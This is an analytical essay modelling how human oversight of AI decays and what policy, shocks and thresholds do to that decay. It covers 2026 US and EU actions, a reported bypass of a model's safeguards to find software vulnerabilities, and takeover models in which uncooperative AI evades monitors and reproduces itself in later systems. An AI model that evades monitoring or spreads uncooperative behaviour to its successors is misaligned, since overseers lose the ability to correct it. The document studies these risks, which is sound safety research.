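A temporary rule delays the decline of review both while it is in force and for some time after it expires. Suppose the log-odds of review normally fall by s a year, and a rule makes them rise by r a year for d years. When the rule expires, the log-odds are r·d higher than when it began, and they take another r·d/s years to fall back to that level. The total delay is d + r·d/s, or d(1 + r/s), years. With r = 0.2, a five-year rule delays the decline by 15 years if s = 0.1 but only 7 years if s = 0.5, so temporary rules help least when review is declining fastest and people most need the delay.

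Delay is harmful for the same reason. If s = 0.5, the log-odds fall by 5 points while a rule is ten years late. If r is then 0.1, recovering those points takes 50 years. Lo and Zhao make a similar point about whether people start to reward aligned AI before or after they lose control over which systems get copied. If the rewards come second, aligned systems have to recover from a smaller share, and a longer gap can mean a longer recovery.

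A temporary measure can have a permanent effect if a model has more than one equilibrium. In the earlier market of signing and automatic firms, the tipping point was one third automatic. If 40% of firms were automatic, a one-off subsidy that cut this to 30% would lead every firm to sign eventually, even with no rule in force. Judging whether a measure is only a stopgap therefore requires knowing whether the model has one equilibrium or several.

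A pause also gives people time to arrange something better. If the annual hazard of an intervention is 0.05 times x, the share of work under review, then a five-year pause when x is 99% reduces the chance that no intervention ever comes by 22%. When x is 10%, the reduction is only 2.5%, because people have little power left to use the time.

However, the pressure may build up while the pause lasts. In an earlier example, an advantage of 0.02 that doubled every ten years took about 50 years to bring the share from 99% to 1%. Suppose the government bans unreviewed AI decisions for the first ten years, but AI keeps improving. The share then reaches 1% only about five months later than it would have without the ban, because the pressure is weakest in those early years. A ten-year ban that starts in year 40 causes a delay of almost six years. Early pauses are therefore best used to prepare a lasting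 rule, since late ones delay the transition more. If the ban also stopped AI from improving, the delay would be the full ten years in either case.

### A race that accidents decide

Lo and Zhao simulate a race in which the timing of shocks determines the outcome. As before, a shock can disable every copy of an AI system at once, and people prefer to restore helpful copies. In this version, people's capacity to restore copies grows with the human population, and AI can repair itself to some extent.

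At the start, people's capacity to restore copies is small compared with the AI's own, so selection favours a share of aligned behaviour below the 0.32 people need to survive in the long run. But AI is still scarce, so its unaligned activity does little harm and the human population grows. This growth raises people's capacity to restore copies, which raises the favoured aligned share. Meanwhile, the AI population also grows, and so does the harm from its unaligned activity.

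People win if the aligned share passes 0.32 before human growth turns negative. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the share reaches that level once people's capacity to restore AI is about 5.8 times the AI's capacity to restore itself. From then on, human growth and AI alignment reinforce each other. If people start to decline first, their capacity shrinks, alignment weakens and the decline speeds up.

Lo and Zhao show two runs with identical parameters and starting points. In one, five shocks hit the AI population during the first human generation and held back its growth. The aligned share passed 0.32 in the fourth generation, and humanity grew without limit. In the other run, only one shock came in the first generation. AI became abundant too soon, the aligned share fell to zero, and the human population declined towards zero while the AI population kept growing. People won within ten human generations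 in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks.

An equilibrium analysis of this model can identify both long-run outcomes but not which one a given society will reach, which may depend on accidents in the first 25 or 30 years. Only shocks that damage AI are useful here. A policy that slowed the growth of the AI population for a generation could presumably achieve the same effect as four extra accidents, and more safely.

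The 52% depends on parameters that Lo and Zhao chose, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts. In the simulation, AI behaviour also adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. Slower adjustment would help people if AI started out more aligned than selection favoured and hurt them if it started out less aligned.

If AI cannot repair itself at all, shocks can still reverse a human decline. As the human population falls, people restore fewer AI copies, so each shock removes more of the AI population. AI then does less harm, and the human population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot tend to zero in this case. In their simulation, the aligned share stays at 0.20, below the required level. The human population declines, the AI population collapses, and the human population then recovers. How late a shock can come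 and still save people therefore depends on how well AI can repair itself without them.

### How fast the United States acted

A US order in 2026 gives some idea of how quickly governments can move. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

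The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

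By the definitions above, this was mainly a pause. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the models' return restored the status quo that existed before the government stepped in. The pause was also partial, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and customers could use them for much of the same work.

Some changes outlasted the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models so that officials can test them before release. DW reports that the conditions for lifting the restrictions included a commitment to detect and address security risks proactively.

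Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Anthropic order began a standing practice, with a pause turning into a rule within about two months. An executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and official approval for a broad launch was reported on 8 July. In August, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such releases but did not publish it.

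If so, it is an unusually fragile rule. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes US policy as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* traces the approach to a preference for broad executive discretion. That discretion let officials act quickly, since nobody had to pass a law. But they or their successors can drop the practice just as quickly, and a company that expects this has less reason to change how it works.

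The order concerned the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, not keeping people in charge of decisions, and it did not require any firm to employ reviewers. The case is good evidence that the US government can take an AI product off the market within a day, but weak evidence that it would use that power to protect human oversight.

### How fast the European Union acted

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. According to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), companies that provide general-purpose models had duties under the Act from 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine them only from 2 August 2026. That is five years and three months after the proposal. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of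 up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The requirement for human oversight will take longer. It is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which had also been due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that key technical standards were not yet available, so companies could not be sure how to show that they complied. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

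If there is no further delay, the oversight requirement will apply about 6.6 years after the Commission proposed it. Legislation at this pace can keep up with a slow decline in human review, but it would come far too late for a fast one. Over those 6.6 years, the share of work under human review would fall from 99% to 98% if s were 0.1, to 78% if s were 0.5, and to 12% if s were 1.

The delay between proposing a law and enforcing it also leaves less time to start an intervention that can take effect before the threshold. Suppose every intervention needs 5.3 years to take effect, as the Commission's enforcement powers did, and h is the chance per year that one starts. With h = 0.05 and a threshold 9.2 years away, the delay raises the chance that nothing takes effect in time from 63% to 82%. With the threshold 46 years away, it raises that chance only from 10% to 13%.

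A regulator also needs enough staff to use its powers. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030.

These cases are weak evidence about the value of h, so they do little to settle whether policy will arrive in time. On a strict view, neither the US order nor the EU law has yet reversed any pressure against human review, which means there has been no effective intervention in the about 5.6 years since April 2021. The chance of that would be 76% if h were 0.05 and still 33% if h were 0.2. Yet with the threshold 9.2 years away and no delay, the chance that no intervention arrives in time is 63% if h is 0.05 and 16% if h is 0.2.

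### Competition also wears down policy

Governments compete with each other too, though the calculations so far have assumed that only firms face competition. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel 2026) recounts that President Trump, within hours of starting his second term, rescinded an order that required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. One argument against the order was that it could make the United States lose its lead over China.

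Critics repeated the same argument within days of the order against Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Beijing company Zhipu AI launched its new model, GLM-5.2, one day after Fable went offline, and that developers around the world began to reconsider their dependence on US technology. Two days later, about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while Zhipu filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) identifies a similar danger in the wider US limits on releasing and exporting models.

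The government lifted the ban after Anthropic had added safeguards and made commitments, so this doesn't establish that competition ended it. The European postponement also has an explanation other than competition. Still, a threat to repeal a rule can succeed much faster than an attempt to write one. The EU took eight months to postpone its oversight rules and will have taken more than six years to apply them.

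To add repeal to the model, suppose rules arrive with hazard h and each rule in force faces a hazard of repeal, ρ. Without a rule, the log-odds of review fall by s a year for an average of 1/h years. Once a rule arrives, they rise by r a year for an average of 1/ρ years. The average change over a full cycle is r/ρ − s/h, so oversight grows in the long run only if r/s is greater than ρ/h.

If rules arrive after 20 years on average and last for ten, they must push oversight up more than twice as hard as competition pushes it down to prevent a long-run decline. With s = 0.1 and r = 0.15, the log-odds of oversight fall by 2 points and recover 1.5 in each 30-year cycle. Oversight still disappears in the end, but the fall from 99% to 1% takes about 550 years instead of 92. With r = 0.25, oversight rises on average, even though competitors repeal every rule. Competition therefore erodes policy in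 this model, but whether oversight survives also depends on how long rules last, and models of disempowerment rarely include an estimate of that.

People can also lose the ability to enforce a rule that still formally exists. Lo and Zhao model a choice between relying on AI, which is better in normal times, and keeping the skills to manage without it, which is better when AI fails. Selection favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of such a failure per human generation divided by the disadvantage of independence in normal times. As that share falls, the penalties people can impose on badly behaved AI shrink in proportion.

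In Lo and Zhao's example, independence reduces a person's offspring by 30%, and aligned behaviour reduces an AI copy's offspring by 20%. Penalties then keep aligned copies ahead only if AI failures occur in at least 12% of human generations. If AI were very reliable, too few independent people would remain to control it. A hospital could lose its ability to work without its software in a few years if it stopped training staff to do so.

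### Shocks that speed up delegation

A shock can also push towards less oversight. In a war, an army that waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to one that doesn't. In a recession, a firm that needs to cut costs this quarter may dismiss its reviewers before it has evidence that it can do without them. If a two-year crisis raised s from 0.1 to 1, it would lower the log-odds by the same amount as 20 ordinary years would, and bring every later milestone forward by 18 years. The formula for temporary rules gives the same answer with r = −1, since 2(1 − 10) = −18.

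Some indirect evidence suggests that military demand works in this direction. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 because the company would not provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. A large customer had made it expensive to insist on limits, in effect creating a rule that changes payoffs in the opposite direction from the rules discussed above.

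Crises have sometimes slowed automation. The Depression and wartime limits on copper delayed AT&T's switch to dial, because replacing operators took money and metal. A firm that already has an AI system can stop reviewing its output without either, so the kind of recession that protected telephone operators could put today's reviewers out of work. A recession could also reduce investment in data centres and slow AI progress. In that case, s might rise in firms that had already automated and fall in those that had not.

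## Can lasting loss come before the limit is reached?

People may lose the means of recovery long before a slow decline ends, so those alive today may not be able to leave much of the problem to their descendants. In the earlier example with s = 0.1, the share of work under human review takes 92 years to fall from 99% to 1%, but it reaches 90% after only 24 years and 50% after 46. Suppose that once less than 90% of work is under review, too few experienced reviewers remain to train new ones, and review can't recover. People would then have only 24 years to prevent a lasting loss.

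The 24 years are a threshold crossing time, the time a quantity takes to first pass a level that matters. The 92 years are a convergence time. The crossing time depends heavily on the threshold. If recovery fails below 95%, the crossing takes 17 years, and if it fails below 75%, it takes 35. An error in the threshold can therefore matter as much as a twofold error in s.

A process with a better limit can cross the threshold sooner. Suppose the share under review heads for 85% instead of zero, and the gap between the share and its limit closes at 10% a year. Starting from 99%, the share passes 90% after about ten years. If firms can't train reviewers below 90%, this market loses that ability 14 years earlier than the one heading for zero, and its share may then not level off at 85%. Comparing only the limits would miss this and favor this market, because most work stays under review forever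 at its limit.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages similarly collapse before machines can do every task. An early threshold also leaves less time for policy intervention, and a threshold at 90% instead of 50% roughly halves that time.

### Dependence and permanent loss

The share of work under review measures how much people depend on machines, but not whether they could stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, separates the two by treating permanent disempowerment as the last step in a sequence in which AI takes over authority for important decisions, people's influence erodes, and realistic ways to restore it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence, because people who have delegated a decision may still have the right to take it back, a replacement for the machine, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

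Two hypothetical hospitals use software to read X-rays. The first lets the software decide every case, but its radiologists practise on old scans and its contract allows it to switch the software off. In the second, a radiologist approves 95% of the readings, but each approval takes five seconds and the hospital hasn't trained a new radiologist in ten years. The second hospital depends less on its software today but is closer to permanently losing the ability to do without it.

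Skills can also outlast the work that required them. If a firm stops both reviewing and training today, and its reviewers are spread evenly across 30-year careers, two thirds of them will still be of working age in ten years. The firm might be able to restart review during that time if their skills haven't faded.

The Sienickis argue that a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can control doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because there may be plenty of margin left, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. They also note that people could be permanently disempowered while remaining alive and prosperous, so it might never show up in income data.

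### Counting the groups that can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure how close people are to such a point. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In this theory, a decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. It is minimal if removing any member would end that power.

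Their three metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens to them as AI systems replace human members.

| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AIs only |
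|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

People's power falls unevenly as the number of AI members on the five-seat committee steadily rises. The first AI member removes six of the ten coalitions in which people can decide by themselves. The third removes the last one and creates the first coalition that needs no people. If restoring a human seat takes a majority vote, people can do it alone while the committee has two AI members. At the threshold of three, people still hold two seats but need an AI's vote to restore another.

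Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose this power: people can lose their seats, AI systems can gain seats, or AI systems can control which options reach the people who vote. The third is the hardest to see. If software picks three candidates from a hundred applicants and a human panel chooses among them, people cast every vote, but the software has already rejected 97 applicants. Someone counting the panel's coalitions would miss this unless they also treated the shortlist as a decision.

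The model has a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. As stated, this condition doesn't require the coalition to consist of AIs. A small group of generals who decided everything would also meet it, so the metric for membership is needed to distinguish human disempowerment by machines from an ordinary dictatorship.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why the terminal state could be irreversible. AIs would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. The last two could prevent recovery well before one coalition controls everything. The distance to the terminal state may therefore overstate how much more power people can lose and still recover.

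The model's key findings don't include a speed or date. The metrics can show how far an institution has moved, but finding its speed would require repeated measurements, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making. Of their proposals, this test seems the most useful for finding a threshold because it measures recovery directly.

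### Capacity that can only fall

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, does give dates. Sahoo argues that governments neglect slow dangers in favour of visible crises, and that AI systems built to capture attention will make this worse. Analysts who should be preventing future problems spend their time on emergencies, and many leave. Governments then delegate more decisions to AI, which further weakens their ability to question it. Once human capacity falls below some level, rebuilding expertise must compete for money with AI systems that already work well, so no institution finds it worthwhile.

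In the model, human capacity C changes each year according to

C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, δ is the loss from delegation, and α is the loss from disuse, which applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09 and reports that capacity falls below the threshold in 15 to 20 years. With other values, the crossing takes between 8 and 50 years.

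If institutions delegate everything and never use their own capacity, that capacity falls by 17% a year. It halves in less than four years and drops to a tenth in 12, and only 2% to 6% is left after 15 to 20 years. The equations include a threshold below which capacity cannot recover, but they give it no value. Even if both loss rates are correct, capacity could cross the threshold after four years or after twenty.

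The irreversibility is also an assumption of the equation. Nothing in it lets capacity grow, so at best capacity stays the same. Sahoo reports that a thorough redesign of institutions, including protected budgets for prevention, leads to recovery, but the equation as written can't produce that. If training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at 23% instead of falling to zero, even with full delegation and complete disuse. Whether 23% was enough to rebuild from would depend on the threshold.

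The evidence for the loss rates is weak. Sahoo combines studies of outsourced manufacturing, private prisons, defence contracting and individual memory, which concern different kinds of loss. In one place he treats a loss of 10–15% a month in people's ability to correct an AI as support for a similar loss per year, but a monthly loss of that size compounds to 72–86% a year. He also cites a psychology paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* as evidence that skills fade.

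Sahoo also classifies US federal spending as prevention or crisis response. By his figures, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and didn't recover when the economy did. It fell by an average of 2.8% a year, far slower than the 17% in the fastest version of his baseline. The figures also show only that Congress didn't restore the money, not that it couldn't. Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget is limited evidence and that the parameters are very uncertain. His mechanism is plausible, but the 15 to 20 years shouldn't be relied on as a forecast.

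### Two pools of AI labour

In 2026, the non-profit research group EleutherAI published a more detailed model, written mainly by David Johnston. It divides the AI labour that companies use to build new AI systems into two pools: cooperative labour, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, and uncooperative labour, which makes those systems harder to oversee or correct. Each pool tends to produce successors like itself.

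Johnston estimates from companies' monitoring data that about 2.5% of AI behaviour is visibly uncooperative. He assumes that monitors catch half of all uncooperative behaviour, so the true share starts at 5%. Several processes then change that share.

- **Leakage.** About 6% of the work that people and cooperative AI put into new systems accidentally produces uncooperative AI. Nothing leaks the other way.
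- **Self-propagation.** Uncooperative labour reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labour does, before any corrections.
- **Correction.** Developers can fix only the misbehaviour that their monitors have covered. At the start, monitors cover half of it and developers have fixed 56% of that half, so corrections stop about 28% of new uncooperative labour.

People do most AI development at the start, so uncooperative AI has little influence on its successors. Its influence grows as AI takes over the work. Under the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. By the model's equations, it would settle at about 16% if monitors kept covering half of all misbehaviour. But uncooperative AI also develops ways to evade the monitors, and their coverage drops to about a third.

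The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar, so a fast boom and a slow one follow the same path at different speeds. Parity is when AI contributes as much as people do to AI development. The table converts the model's results to years after parity, assuming that AI labour doubles every five months. Parity comes about a year after the start.

| Path | Uncooperative share reached | Time after parity |
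|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 10% | 1.4 years |
| Central estimate | 20% | More than 5 years |
| Fastest quarter of failing paths | 20% | 5 months or less |
| Median failing path | 20% | 1.4 years |
| Slowest quarter of failing paths | 20% | More than 3 years |

The failing paths in the table come from random draws of the uncertain parameters and end with more than 20% uncooperative labour. If AI labour doubled every ten months instead, all the times in the table would be twice as long, but the limits would not change.

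EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk. On the central path, the share passes 10% 1.4 years after parity but still hasn't reached its limit more than five years after parity. The convergence time would therefore be a poor guide to when to act.

Johnston calls the 10% line somewhat arbitrary, and it is not a known point of no return. It also marks roughly where the model stops being reliable. Beyond it, a larger uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one instead of only hiding from it, and developers might divert resources from building AI to fixing it. The crossing times therefore measure only how long it takes to reach a warning line.

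Random variation makes paths more likely to cross an early threshold. With constant rates, 35% of the sampled paths stay below 10%. When leakage and self-propagation vary moderately over time, only 25–29% do, and when they vary strongly, 20–27% do. The share falls because a bad period can push an otherwise safe path over the threshold, while a good period does little to make such a path safer.

Early warnings may also leave little time. If observed misbehaviour at parity is no higher than today, the chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60%. Otherwise it falls to 29%. The same test separates the paths better when AI labour is five times human labour, with chances of 79% and 22%. But that happens about a year after parity, when developers on the central path would have only about five months left before the share passed 10%. Even then, a good record can't rule out a bad path, because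 every good path in the sample has a bad one on which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it.

In a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston calls the model's predictions "not at all robust" and puts little weight on them. If self-propagation were only 3–4% more effective, uncooperative AI would take over completely. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself, although almost none does today. Johnston expects that to change, but if only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. The model can't establish which future is likely, because its limit can be 1.5%, 25% or 100% depending on self-propagation, which nobody has measured well.

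It also concerns control of AI development, not human influence in general.

### Disturbances that grow before they fade

Ecologists have met the same problem with animal populations. Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Long transients in ecology*, write that population studies have traditionally focused on long-term behaviour and largely ignored transients. A small disturbance to a stable equilibrium eventually dies away, but it may first grow, perhaps enough to wipe out a species that the model predicts will survive.

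In 1997, Michael Neubert and Hal Caswell proposed measures of this growth. An equilibrium's reactivity is the fastest rate at which any small disturbance can initially grow. If it is positive, some disturbances grow before they shrink. The amplification envelope is the greatest possible size of a disturbance at each later time, relative to its initial size. Neubert, Caswell and Solow (2008), in *Reactivity and the transient responses of ecological systems to perturbations*, report that models of lakes, forests, and predators and their prey can all be highly reactive.

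The same thing could happen to human oversight. Suppose a recession leaves the training of reviewers 10% below normal. Training recovers, with the shortfall v shrinking at 20% a year. Meanwhile, each percentage point of shortfall adds half a point a year to the shortage u of qualified reviewers, and recruitment shrinks that shortage at 10% a year:

du/dt = 0.5v − 0.1u, dv/dt = −0.2v.

In the long run, both u and v return to zero, so the equilibrium is full staffing. But the shortage of reviewers starts at zero, reaches 10% after about three years and peaks at 12.5% after seven. If training programmes can't function with more than 10% of reviewers missing, they fail in the fourth year and staffing never recovers. The equations don't include this failure, so a proof that they lead back to full staffing would be correct but wouldn't help the people who run the programmes.

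Neubert and Caswell's reactivity is the largest eigenvalue of (M + Mᵀ)/2, where M is the matrix of coefficients in the two equations. Here it is about 0.105, so some disturbances initially grow at about 10% a year, even though every disturbance eventually fades.

The effect depends on which part of the system the shock hits. If the recession had removed 10% of the reviewers and left training unchanged, the shortage would have shrunk from the first day. Verdy and Caswell (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of reactive ecological dynamics*, found a similar difference in a model of predators and prey. The disturbance that grew most affected only the predators, and it peaked after 5.7 time units. They also show that the measured growth depends on how much weight the analyst gives each variable. For disempowerment, the variable to watch is whichever one has the threshold.

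Verdy and Caswell point out that an ecosystem may not finish responding to one disturbance before the next arrives. In the reviewer example, a second identical recession seven years after the first would raise the peak shortage from 12.5% to 22.5%. An institution that can survive any single shock may still fail if shocks keep coming before it has recovered.

### States that only look stable

A model can also stay in a tolerable state for a long time before it reaches a bad limit. In *Transient phenomena in ecology*, Hastings, Abbott and colleagues define a long transient as a pattern that lasts a long time without being stable and then changes in a much shorter time. One cause is a "ghost attractor". They compare the state of an ecosystem to a ball on an uneven surface, where a hollow is a stable equilibrium. If the surface slowly changes until the hollow disappears, the ball will eventually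 roll away, but the ground there is nearly flat, so it may stay for a long time.

A long transient can occur when a native species competes with an invader. If conditions are close to those that would let both survive, the native species can remain abundant for a long time even though the invader will eventually replace it. Anyone who stopped watching too early would conclude that the two could coexist. Another kind of long transient, a crawl-by, happens when a system approaches an unstable equilibrium from one direction and leaves slowly in another.

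Long transients also occur outside models. Hastings and colleagues list European populations of voles and grouse that followed one pattern of change for about 30 years before switching to another. When people destroy a habitat, some species that depend on it can take up to a century to die out. Ecologists call this an extinction debt. The decisive loss has already happened, but a count of the surviving species doesn't yet show it.

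Human review could pass through a state like this. Suppose firms soon stop reviewing their simplest work, and then insurers and customers resist further cuts. Their resistance weakens again once unreviewed work is common. If u is the percentage of work that goes unreviewed, it might grow by

0.05 + 0.02(u − 5)²

percentage points a year. Growth almost stops at 5%, but not quite, so there is no equilibrium there. The unreviewed share takes 80 years to rise from zero to 10%. It then takes only nine years to rise from 10% to 100%. The limit is a complete loss of review, and for 80 years at least 90% of work remains under review. The collapse needs no new technology, law or crisis to set it off.

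*Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* reports the same pattern in simulations of people and the ecosystems they depend on. Systems that had already passed a tipping point looked stable for long periods and then collapsed quickly without any recent disturbance, so the cause would not be found in the years just before the collapse.

The ghost in EleutherAI's model is more worrying. If uncooperative AI spread 5% more effectively than cooperative AI, its share would head for 100% instead of settling near 25%. By a rough calculation from the model's equations, the share would still take about 30 years to rise from 30% to 60%. AI labour would have to double more than 70 times in those years, and Johnston doesn't trust the model at such high shares, so this is an illustration of how a ghost works, not a forecast.

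Even when people can't change the limit, they can aim for a longer transient. *Characterizing Long Transients in Consumer–Resource Systems With Group Defense* notes that managers who learn that a valuable state is only a long transient can try to prolong it. Near a ghost, a small change can have a large effect. If a modest tax on unreviewed work cut the constant in the formula above from 0.05 to 0.0125, the rise from zero to 10% would take about 180 years instead of 80. A slightly larger tax that made the constant negative would create a real equilibrium just below 5%.

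A small shock can do as much harm. According to *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026), random disturbances can shorten the time a system spends near a ghost. In the review example, a crisis that suddenly raised the unreviewed share from 3% to 8% would use up 63 of the 80 years.
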